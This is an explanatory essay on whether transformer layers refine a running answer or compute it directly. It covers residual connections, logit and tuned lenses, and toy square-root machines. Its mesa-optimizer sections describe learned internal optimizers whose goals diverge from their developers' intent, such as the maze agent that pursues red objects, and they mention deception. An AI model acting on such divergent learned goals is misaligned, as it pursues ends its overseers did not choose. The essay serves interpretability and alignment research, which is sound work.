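# Iterative refinement versus direct computation inside transformers, and what the difference says about internal optimization

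## What is being asked, and what each answer would look like

A transformer is a neural network that passes its input through a stack of layers, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer does arithmetic with its own learned numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect every weight, but researchers still disagree about how to describe what the stack does. One description is iterative refinement, in which the layers share a running answer and improve it step by step by applying the same or a similar operation. The other is direct computation, in which the layers do different jobs, once each, and the answer appears when the last needed job is done.

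Each description could hold for a different part of the same network. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) calls them the iterative inference hypothesis and the circuit hypothesis, and presents them as "non-competing".

Much of the interest in the question comes from AI safety, where the worry is about a more specific process called internal optimization, in which a network compares candidates by an objective represented inside it and keeps the better ones. Such a network has something close to a goal, which may differ from the one its developers intended. Refinement and internal optimization both move towards a good answer over many steps, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

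### The parts of a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it carries information between layers but does no processing itself.

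A layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information from the vectors of other tokens into this one. The MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network in its own right) then works on each token's vector separately. If $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, $a_l$ the attention sublayer's output and $m_l$ the MLP's, then

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

After the last layer, an output head converts the vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

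The equation doesn't favour either description, because a layer can correct a number that is already there or put a new number where there was a zero. The final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers added. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents that sum under the heading "The Residual Stream and Iterative Refinement". *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) starts from the same additions but likens a transformer to a straight-line program, meaning one without loops, in which each layer fills in one or more components of the vector that no other layer fills in.

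*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what different layers add to the stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of the seven model families studied, a layer's contribution tends to point partly against that of the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity is about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 an exact reversal. For random vectors of this size, even −0.1 would be a six-sigma event. Layers further apart show no such opposition on average. The models in those five families fit neither picture neatly, because their layers don't each fill in a slot and leave it alone, or simply add one improvement to another.

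Researchers have two main tools for finding out what the numbers in the stream mean. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the state carries information about the fact, but not that the network uses it. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives the example of a probe for "king safety" in the chess program AlphaZero. The probe may actually detect the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety, and there is no obvious way to tell. Activation patching comes closer to testing whether the network uses the information. The experimenter copies an internal state from one run into another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. But facts inside a network are interconnected, so it is hard to say what it would mean to change only the network's assessment of king safety.

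### Four claims

Someone who says that a transformer refines its answer may mean any of four things.

1. Gradual improvement: predictions read from successive layers come closer and closer to the final output.
2. Repeated update: the same operation recurs at successive depths.
3. Convergence: further steps change the state less and less. In the ideal case it reaches a fixed point, a state that another step leaves unchanged.
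4. Internal optimization: the network compares candidates by an objective of its own and keeps the better ones.

Gradual improvement is the easiest of these to observe, but it establishes the least, because a computation whose stages have nothing in common can also improve gradually. Its partial results are often closer to the final result than its starting point was. In six transformers that make predictions from tables of data, Balef and colleagues found that the internal states of examples from different classes generally move further apart with depth. Either refinement or a well-ordered sequence of unrelated steps could produce that pattern.

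Gradual improvement doesn't require a search either. NicholasKees and janus bring up the ordinary image classifier, which narrows a picture full of noise and irrelevant detail, layer by layer, to a single class. Few people who worry about internal optimization are worried about this kind of narrowing.

Repeated update and convergence are more demanding criteria, but a process can meet both without searching. A program that keeps halving a number repeats one operation and converges to zero without comparing alternatives.

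A network could also search without showing gradual improvement. As NicholasKees and janus point out, a good searcher often works on something other than complete solutions. A chess player may first look for threats that any workable plan has to deal with, and only then look for a move. If a network worked this way, a researcher who read out its preferred move at every stage might see nothing sensible until the end.

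### Four ways to find the square root of 10

The differences are easier to see in a case small enough to work by hand. Suppose four machines each compute the square root of 10, which is 3.16228 to five decimals. Each keeps its current answer where an observer can read or overwrite it.

The first is a lookup table, which has the answer in storage and returns it in one step.

The series machine treats 10 as 9 × (1 + 1/9), so √10 is 3 × √(1 + 1/9), which expands into 3 + 1/6 − 1/216 + 1/3888 and so on. The machine has one stage for each term. This is direct computation spread over several stages, because each stage works out its own term from the input, by its own formula, and adds it to the total.

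Newton's machine applies the rule $x \to (x + 10/x)/2$ repeatedly. If $x$ is too small, then $10/x$ is too large, and the rule averages the two.

The search machine tries every tenth from 0 to 5, scores each candidate by $|x^2 - 10|$, and keeps the one with the smallest score, which is 3.2. It then tries every hundredth within 0.05 of 3.2, and then every thousandth within 0.005 of the best hundredth.

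| Machine | Answer after each stage | The same, if someone overwrites the first answer with 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 3.16228 | 4 |
| Series | 3, 3.1667, 3.1620, 3.1623 | 4, 4.1667, 4.1620, 4.1623 |
| Newton's rule | 3, 3.1667, 3.16228 | 4, 3.25, 3.1635, 3.16228 |
| Search | 3.2, 3.16, 3.162 | 4, 3.95, 3.945 |

Watching the answers alone distinguishes the lookup table from the series and Newton's rule, but it does little to distinguish those two from each other. Their first two readings are the same, and both approach the root in smaller and smaller steps, so a researcher who could only watch would report gradual improvement and apparent convergence for either one.

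Overwriting the answer partway through shows the difference between the two methods. Newton's rule returns to 3.16228 within three steps of the overwrite. The series carries the error of 1 to the end, because its later stages compute their terms from the input and don't use the total.

Repeating a stage is also a useful test. Applying Newton's rule once more at the end barely changes the result, while running the series' second stage twice adds 1/6 twice and gives 3.329. Swapping stages is a weaker test than it seems, because a sum is the same in any order. The series therefore gives the same result when its stages are reordered, even though it doesn't repeat any operation.

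The search machine does not recover after the reset because it tries only numbers close to 4, and it ends at 3.945. A search that covered the whole range in every round would have recovered. Recovery is therefore good evidence of an update that corrects errors, but it does not show whether any candidates compete.

What gives the search away is the candidates it rejects. In the first round 3.1 has a score of 0.39 and loses to 3.2, which has 0.24. Overwrite the 0.39 with 0.1, and the machine keeps 3.1 instead and finishes at 3.155. None of the other machines contains a score to overwrite. One can also replace the scoring rule: with $|x^3 - 10|$ in its place, and no other change, the same machine finds the cube root of 10, 2.154. (Changing the 10 to a 7 would be too weak a test. Newton's rule passes it, and finds the square root of 7.)

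Nobody knows in advance whether a real network contains such scores, or where they are. *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, proposes looking for them in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The hypothesis is that the network holds candidate plans and evaluations of how good they are, and that probes could find both.

### Mesa-optimizers

The search machine is a simple version of a system that worries alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans or the like, for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training a neural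 network fits this definition because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. When training finds a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below".

Developers choose the training objective, but a mesa-optimizer's internal objective is whatever happened to work well during training, so the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. If every door in training is red, training scores can't distinguish an agent whose internal objective is "reach something red" from one whose objective is "reach a door", because both earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first agent will competently navigate to the furniture.

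*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure, so behaviour can't settle whether a system is one. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm for doing so; a person did the optimizing when they designed it. According to the paper, the same is generally true of an image classifier. Finding out whether a network is a mesa-optimizer therefore requires looking at what its layers are doing. This could also have practical benefits. Rubi Hudson's *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) describes the hope that whoever finds the search process could read off its goal, and perhaps even replace it. Hudson thinks it would also be useful to show conclusively that a network does not search, because that would suggest a limited ability to generalize and so make deception less likely.

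The definition is clear about the search machine, the lookup table and the series, but it is harder to apply to Newton's rule. In textbook form, Newton's method for solving $x^2 - 10 = 0$ subtracts $(x^2 - 10)/2x$ from $x$ at every step, which simplifies to the averaging rule. Only the textbook form computes the error $x^2 - 10$ at each step, though both forms give identical answers for every starting point. So whether the machine "explicitly represents" its objective depends on which of two equivalent formulas a programmer wrote, and nobody wrote either one for a trained network.

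*Critical Point Finding with Newton-MR by Analogy to Computing Square Roots* (2019) has a section that treats computing a square root as an optimization problem, and there is a respectable case that Newton's rule optimizes. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) makes this case with nearly the same example. Flint computes the square root of 2 by gradient descent, which takes small repeated steps downhill on an error function, and observes that the program still reaches the right answer if its estimate is overwritten while it runs. Most software would crash or return nonsense. Flint takes this robustness as the mark of an optimizing system, which moves from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of targets and continues to do so after a disturbance. Newton's rule meets this criterion, and Flint accepts that a ball rolling into a valley does too.

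Critics object to that last case. A reviewer of the essay argued that its definition just describes an attractor, a standard notion in dynamical systems, and that pandemics and runaway global warming would also count as optimizers under it. The wiki page *Defining optimization* acknowledges that most definitions include attractors and classifies them as "boring optimization".

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization. Selection tries many options and gets feedback on each, as a chess program does with moves. Control has only one path and must steer well along it, as a guided missile does. Demski objects that the definition given by Hubinger and colleagues covers only selection. Newton's rule resembles control because it adjusts one number at a time. It could also count as selection, because only its final answer matters and Demski puts stochastic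 gradient descent, which also adjusts a single candidate, in that category. If the definition requires a comparison between candidates, Newton's rule doesn't qualify, because it never has two numbers to compare. That requirement is the safer standard for interpreting experiments on networks, since a looser one would count every repeated correction as a search.

### Too narrow, or too vague to test

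Matthew Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) criticizes the definition on different grounds. Barnett argues that most human decisions involve no explicit objective function, so humans don't qualify, even though they are supposed to be the standard example. The definition also misses important failures. Suppose a network learns to collect keys because going to the nearest key was a good proxy for the reward in training. It may do no internal search and only use a heuristic like "follow the wall until you see a key, then go to it", but it will still go after keys when doing so no longer matches the reward. Barnett prefers the term "malign generalization", which covers any system that does something bad enough outside training that its developers would have preferred it to fail outright.

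A researcher who co-wrote the 2019 paper replied in the comments and was happy to drop the claim that agents are really optimizers, but kept the claim that a system's goals, however one describes them, can differ from the criterion that selected it. Another commenter defended the attention to search with an analogy about three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day. Carol never does, though she would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour planning a breakout. Bob is more like Carol than Alice, but a prison architect should treat him like Alice. A network that searches only some of the time could be dangerous in the same way, so finding that it relies mostly on heuristics would be little reassurance.

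That reply seems right within its limits, and it means that showing a network does not search would not rule out a case like Barnett's key collector. Hubinger and colleagues had already written in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe objectives they worry about. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define".

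The complaint about vagueness matters more to anyone planning an experiment. Hudson tries to define search broadly enough to cover random trial and error, gradient descent and binary search, but concludes that the definition is useless because almost anything would satisfy it. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* (2023) makes a similar point about attention, which might technically count as search because it scans many inputs and gives more weight to some of them. A narrow definition, on the other hand, can miss real searches. An experimenter who looks for candidate moves in a format that a linear probe can read, and finds none, has ruled out little beyond that format. Hudson suggests looking for the components of search, such as generating, evaluating, comparing and selecting options, because each is easier to define than the whole.

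Patrawala and colleagues interpret the layer corrections they found as "propose-and-reject", in which one layer proposes features and the next removes the inappropriate ones. That sounds much like the search machine. Their interventions show that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the strength of what the previous layer wrote, which is evidence that the second layer responds to the first. But a thermostat responds to temperature in much the same way without searching. The layers may both generate and eliminate features, but to count as a search, they would also need a score that an experimenter could overwrite to make a rejected feature survive. Opposing vectors alone don't show that such a score exists.

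There are also reasons to expect that an ordinary transformer won't contain a clean search, whatever the definition. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps the network can take for one token. Each layer also has its own weights, so if a search needs a subroutine five times, such as one that scores a candidate, the network has to learn it five times. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* concludes that networks will rely on a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts, and predicts that a transformer trained on the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items under a weight limit) will not rediscover the textbook algorithm. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a large network has room for many copies of a useful routine and, with enough layers, might well learn the textbook method. Some networks do appear to search, and the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural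 network that plans* describe one as a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

The argument from separate weights also depends on the architecture, as *Clarifying mesa-optimization* acknowledges. It is much weaker for a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers several times, because training then has to find the scoring routine only once. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses reports about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that mention this design.

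## Why residual connections favour small improving steps

The idea that layers refine a running answer comes from image classifiers. In 2015 a design called the residual network, or ResNet, made it practical to train classifiers with more than a hundred layers. It groups layers into blocks and adds each block's output to its input, much as a transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream:

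$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the internal state that enters block $i$, and $F_i(h_i)$ is what the block adds. The residual connection is the path that carries $h_i$ past the block unchanged.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from a trained ResNet with 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks, and tested it on small photographs without retraining. Accuracy hardly changed, except for a modest drop at the few blocks that shrink the image. Deleting any one layer of VGG, an older design without residual connections, reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling the ResNet's blocks raised the error only gradually. These results are hard to reconcile with the traditional view of deep networks, in which each layer builds more abstract features than the last, from edges to shapes to objects.

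Veit and colleagues explained this by counting routes. Data can go through each block or around it, so a network with $n$ blocks contains $2^n$ routes from input to output. Deleting a block closes half of them and leaves the rest intact. On this reading, a ResNet resembles an ensemble of smaller networks that pool their outputs, and its blocks don't need to refine anything. Almost all of the training signal came from short routes, through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. A network trained with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time reached an error of 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full network.

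Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, thought the committee picture didn't explain how a block can keep working when its input changes. They proposed that the blocks within a stage (a run of blocks between two changes in the size of the internal state) all estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the others refine it. A new level of abstraction begins only with the next stage.

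If that proposal is right, $a^k - A$ should average zero over many images at every block, where $a^k$ is the value of a feature after block $k$ and $A$ is the value it is approaching. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet. The average error was close to zero in three of the four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the blocks underestimated the final values.

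The shrinking spread is limited evidence for refinement. $A$ can't be observed directly, so the natural stand-in is the stage's final output, and the series machine for the square root of 10 closes in on its final value in the same way. The measurement therefore supports gradual improvement but doesn't show that refinement produces it. The deletion results fit a committee about as well as they fit refinement.

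### The first-order argument

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a reason to expect refinement from the residual connection itself. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Let $L(h)$ be the loss if the output head read the state $h$ immediately, with no further blocks. The gradient $\nabla L(h)$ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. For a small update,

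$$L(h + F(h)) \approx L(h) + F(h)\cdot\nabla L(h)$$

The dot product is negative when the update points away from the direction of rising loss, and then the loss falls. Applying the same step to every block from the first state $h_1$ to the final state $h_N$ gives

$$L(h_N) \approx L(h_1) + \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\nabla L(h_j)$$

Training minimizes the left side, so it pushes the sum down, and a straightforward way to do that is to make every term negative. Without residual connections, a layer replaces the old state instead of shifting it slightly, so there is no small step to expand.

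The argument doesn't guarantee that every block helps, because training controls only the blocks' combined effect on the loss. A block can raise the loss if its output allows a later block to lower it by more. The approximation also leaves out terms that grow with the square of the update, so it fails when updates are large.

A two-variable example shows both how the argument works and how it fails. The loss is $L = x^2 + 2y^2$, and the starting point is $(2, 1)$, where the loss is 6 and the gradient is $(4, 4)$. The table gives the cosine of the angle between each step and the gradient, so −1 means the step points directly against the gradient and 0 means it is at right angles to it.

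| Update | Cosine with gradient | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.1) | −1 | −0.8 | −0.77 |
| (−0.2, 0) | −0.71 | −0.8 | −0.76 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0 | +0.03 |
| (−3, −3) | −1 | −24 | +3 |

The last update points in exactly the right direction but increases the loss because it overshoots the minimum. A negative cosine between an update and the loss gradient is therefore evidence of improvement only if the update is also small.

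### Early blocks build, later blocks refine

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured both quantities in four ResNets. The average cosine was negative for every block, and more negative in the higher ones. It was around −0.1 in the last block of a 110-layer network.

The sizes of the blocks' changes were less uniform. In two of the networks, the first few blocks, especially the very first, added vectors up to twice as long as the state they received. The later blocks added much less. Deleting the earliest blocks was catastrophic for these two networks, while deleting most of the later ones had little effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that the early blocks build new features and the later blocks refine them.

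The other two networks showed a milder split. They have extra layers between stages with no residual connection around them, and those layers seem to build much of the representation. So how much a block refines depends partly on whether other parts of the network can do that building.

The late changes mostly corrected borderline images, those where a shift of less than ten percentage points in probability would flip the classification. They also somewhat increased the loss on images that the network already classified correctly.

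### The same measurement in a language model

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, pointed out that the derivation applies to any network with residual connections. In an appendix, they repeated the cosine measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers, comparing each layer's update with the loss gradient at the same point over about 16 million tokens of text.

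In every layer the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, though its size never exceeded 0.05. To find out what chance would produce, Belrose and colleagues drew 250 random vectors with 8,388,608 entries each, as many as the real vectors have, and computed the cosine for every pair. Only 5% of those cosines fell below −0.0006, whereas virtually all of the real ones did.

The random baseline is easy to beat. Random vectors spread their length evenly over millions of entries, but Belrose and colleagues report that a transformer's states often contain a few entries with very high variance. Vectors dominated by a few hundred entries would often have cosines of 0.05 by chance. Chance would produce positive and negative values equally often, though, so the consistent sign is better evidence than the size.

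At a cosine of −0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The remaining 99.75% may be useful, for example as information that later layers need, but this test doesn't measure it. Each layer's update is therefore better described as having a slight, reliable tilt towards lower loss than as a gradient step.

The 95% figure also needs care because each vector in the comparison covers a whole sequence of 2,048 tokens rather than a single prediction. A layer could make many individual predictions worse and still have a negative cosine on nearly every sequence.

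Whether the steps are small enough for the approximation depends on the layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared the length of each layer's contribution with that of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The first-order argument is therefore safest for much of the second half.

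But small late steps are partly a by-product of the architecture. Each sublayer rescales its input to a standard size, so at the start of training all sublayers write vectors of about the same length. The stream gets longer as these vectors are added. If 64 layers each add an unrelated vector of length 1, the total has a length of about 8, and the next layer's contribution is only an eighth of that. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but as Csordás and colleagues note, most developers penalize large weights. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that the length of the stream grows by orders of magnitude with depth across 16 language models. Late steps could therefore be small even if the layers were doing unrelated work.

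### Whose gradient is it?

Computing the gradient requires the correct answer, which the researcher has but the network does not. A language model processing a sentence, for example, has no access to the next word. A layer's update can depend only on the states it receives, so it can't respond to the loss on the current example.

Suppose the output head gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 for a certain internal state, but 80% of the images that produce this state are cats. A later block detects whiskers and adds 1 to the score for "cat". For this kind of output head, the dot product of the block's output with the loss gradient is the amount added to the score times the difference between the predicted probability and the truth. It is 1 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.5 for a cat and 1 × (0.5 − 0) = +0.5 for anything else. The average is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3, so the block's output points against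 the gradient on average.

The whisker detector passes the test on average, even though it contains no loss or gradient and doesn't compare candidates. The test detects that the block uses information the output head was not yet using, which any useful layer might do.

Jastrzębski and colleagues mention a resemblance to gradient boosting, which builds a predictor out of many small models, each fitted to reduce the error that the earlier ones leave. The small models can be different from one another, and after training the predictor only adds up their outputs, so all the optimization happened during training. Something similar may be true of a ResNet or a transformer, and the gradient measurement would look the same either way.

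The series machine passes too. If the loss is the squared distance from √10, every term after the first points directly against the gradient, so the cosine is −1 each time. No layer of Pythia scores that well, yet the series machine uses direct computation. Finding that the steps are small doesn't help rule out such machines. *Representing smooth functions as compositions of near-identity functions* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, a smooth function can be broken into any number of near-identity steps. The result doesn't require those steps to repeat an algorithm.

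*Provable Optimal Transport with Transformers* (Daneshmand, 2024) states the iterative inference hypothesis in a stronger form, that residual connections let networks implement gradient descent across their layers. The transformer constructed there does this, but its objective comes from data in the prompt, so the layers can compute the gradient themselves. The cosines from Pythia are not evidence that Pythia does anything similar.

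### Sharing and repeating blocks

If the later blocks all do the same job, one set of weights should work for all of them. In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, Liao and Poggio (2016) observed that a ResNet whose blocks share weights is exactly a recurrent network, which applies one operation repeatedly. Their weight-sharing ResNets kept most of the accuracy of ordinary ones on small photographs.

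Jastrzębski and colleagues had more trouble sharing weights in a deeper, 110-layer network. When they made all blocks from the fifth onward in each stage share weights, the network fitted the training data worse than the ordinary version and did worse on new images than a 38-layer network with about as many weights. Repeating one operation had made the internal values explode at the start of training.

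The remedy was to give each repetition its own normalization, the step that rescales values inside a block, and to start with a small scale. Liao and Poggio had also found that sharing normalization statistics hurt performance. Test error was then 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for the ordinary 110-layer one, which has three times as many weights. So one set of weights can replace the later blocks' separate weights and add only about half a percentage point of error, if the network trains that way from the start. The repetitions aren't quite identical, because each has its own scale and shift. The result also doesn't show that blocks with separate weights learn the same operation.

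*Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) offers more direct evidence on that last point. Li and Papyan approximated each block of trained ResNets by a linear map and found that the directions on which the blocks act most strongly line up across depths. This suggests that the blocks do something similar, which gradual improvement alone would not show. However, they also found that internal states move through the network in a straight line, and a process can move steadily in one direction without settling.

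Applying a block more times than in training shows whether its repeated updates converge. When Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of a trained network 20 extra times, the activations exploded until the researchers scaled down the block's output. With that correction, accuracy on about 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but overall test loss increased.

Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, studied ResNets on a toy problem in which a network has to undo a simple rescaling of two numbers. They wrote down an algorithm that a ResNet can represent, which repeatedly corrects its error and stops at the answer. The ResNets they trained approached the answer just as smoothly, but when the last block was applied extra times, they moved past it at the same speed. This happened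 even when all the blocks shared weights, so repeating the same update doesn't guarantee convergence.

Lippl and colleagues then forced larger image classifiers to converge by limiting how much each block could amplify differences between its inputs. Accuracy fell, which they take as a sign that ordinary ResNets perform well partly because their blocks aren't forced to converge.

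## Reading a prediction at every layer with the logit lens and tuned lens

Comparing a layer's update with the loss gradient shows whether the update helped, but not what the network would have answered at that depth. A lens estimates that answer by taking the residual stream partway through the stack, skipping the remaining layers and converting the vector into a prediction. A 48-layer model gives 48 successive predictions of the same next token. If the layers refine a running answer, these predictions should look like successive drafts of the final one.

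### GPT-2 through the logit lens

The original lens needs no training because it borrows the model's own output head. That head rescales the final vector to a standard size, a step written Norm, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The results are scores called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. The logit lens does the same to the vector $h_l$ that enters layer $l$:

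$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_l)\big)$$

This amounts to assuming that layer $l$ and everything after it would have added nothing.

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applied the logit lens to GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 layers. The earliest layers gave nonsense or simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and later layers gave better guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early reading was "oreceptor" and a later one was the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the reading changed from "million" to a comma, though the text continued with "billion". In most cases, the middle layers already ranked the model's final prediction near the top of the 50,257-token vocabulary. nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 forms a fairly good guess around the middle and that the later layers refine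 it.

In one exception, the text began by saying that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter. Its second sentence broke off after "Other times, when people say", and GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word. The word ranked low until the last few layers and then jumped to the top. This looks more like retrieval than refinement, since no series of improving guesses preceded the jump.

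The lens's success is a little surprising, because GPT-2 could have rotated its vectors at every layer, which would preserve all the information but make the readings meaningless. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why it doesn't. Residual connections tend to preserve the vector's format from one layer to the next. Training also penalizes the squares of the weights, which favors spreading a change over many layers. Ten weights of 0.1 add a total of 0.1 to the penalty, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1. The second reason also weakens the case for refinement, because the penalty would produce smooth curves even if the network gained nothing by working gradually.

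### An answer that never changes

Suppose a network has three possible answers, A, B and C. Its first layer gives them the logits (1, 0, 0), and each of the next two layers adds 1 to the logit for A. The table shows what a logit lens would read. Its last column uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution $q$ is from a reference distribution $p$:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

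It is zero when the two are identical, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. Here $p$ is the final output.

| After layer | Logits | Probability of A | KL divergence from the final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 | 0.40 bits |
| 2 | (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 0.08 bits |
| 3 | (3, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 0 |

The probability of A rises smoothly and the divergence falls smoothly, yet the network settled on A at the first layer and never reconsidered. The second and third layers only amplify. (In a real transformer the normalization step would cancel a uniform stretching of the whole vector, so the part that encodes A has to grow relative to the rest.)

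*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, illustrates the logit lens with a 12-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. It describes the token C as entering the top 20 predictions at layer 6 and then growing stronger until it ranks first at the end. Amplification would explain the growth after layer 6. As a precaution, one can count how often the top prediction changes. *UpLoop* (2026) does this for a looped model, where most top predictions stay the same from one loop to the next but some change. In the toy network, the top prediction never changes.

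The zero in the last row holds by definition, because the last reading is the output. Every lens curve ends at its target, whether or not the network would stay there if it had more layers. A lens curve therefore can't show that the network is approaching a fixed point.

### A separate lens for each layer

The logit lens fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the current input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its predictions were not interpretable before layer 21.

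The logit lens is also biased: its average prediction over many texts differs from the model's average output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the difference was 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues object that a biased series of readings can't represent a belief changing in response to evidence. If a lens regularly gives some token too little probability, an observer could bet, before the later layers run, that the probability will rise, and expect to profit.

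They traced the trouble to two causes. Later layers add something that isn't zero on average, so leaving them out shifts the vector. The format of the vector also drifts with depth, and a few entries with very large variance appear at some layers and not at others. The tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, which is a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$ fitted separately for each layer:

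$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimize the average KL divergence of the lens's prediction from the model's final output, even when that output is wrong. Training ran for 250 steps on a total of about 65 million tokens and took under an hour for a full set of lenses.

Belrose and colleagues tested the result on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT, Pythia and BLOOM. The tuned lens was much less biased and predicted text better than the logit lens across the board, including on the models where the logit lens had failed. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives figures for a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens:

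| Reading taken | Logit lens correct | Tuned lens correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before any layer | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After layer 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| After layer 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| After layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The lens could predict better by relying on features the model doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues added two causal tests. In the first, they searched for the direction in the residual stream whose removal changed the lens's prediction most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed the same directions from the model's residual stream while it ran. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that influenced the lens also influenced the model.

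The second test replaced the values along the ten most influential directions in Pythia 160M with those from an unrelated text, then checked whether the lens's prediction and the model's output shifted in the same way. The shifts agreed more at later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

### What a smooth average hides

Accuracy in *Darkness Visible* rises at every layer, but predictions for some tokens go from right to wrong along the way. The tuned lens ranked the correct token first at some layer for 47% of tokens, but only 39% were correct at the final layer. So for about 8% of tokens, or one in six of those it ever got right, the prediction was correct at an earlier layer and wrong at the end.

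An accuracy curve shows only the balance of gains and losses. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in blanks in a text instead of writing from left to right. It separately counts the predictions that change from wrong to right between adjacent layers and those that change from right to wrong. In the later layers, the corrections outnumber the new errors. This is better evidence of gradual improvement than a rising curve, because large unstable changes in both directions could also produce the curve. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports less stable predictions in three models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. The tuned lens readings fluctuated considerably in the early and middle layers, and switched between yes and no more often when the researchers added noise to the image.

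Predictions can also become less accurate as they approach the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models prompts containing worked examples with wrong answers. Readings from an early layer were more accurate than the final output, which fell to chance level in three of the models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to study a different failure, in which a model asked to count characters encodes the right count but later layers suppress it. Such failures are among the most useful things a lens can find for someone auditing a model. Claims of "gradual improvement" therefore need to specify whether predictions are compared with the model's own output or with the correct answer, because the two comparisons can give opposite results.

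### Frequent words first

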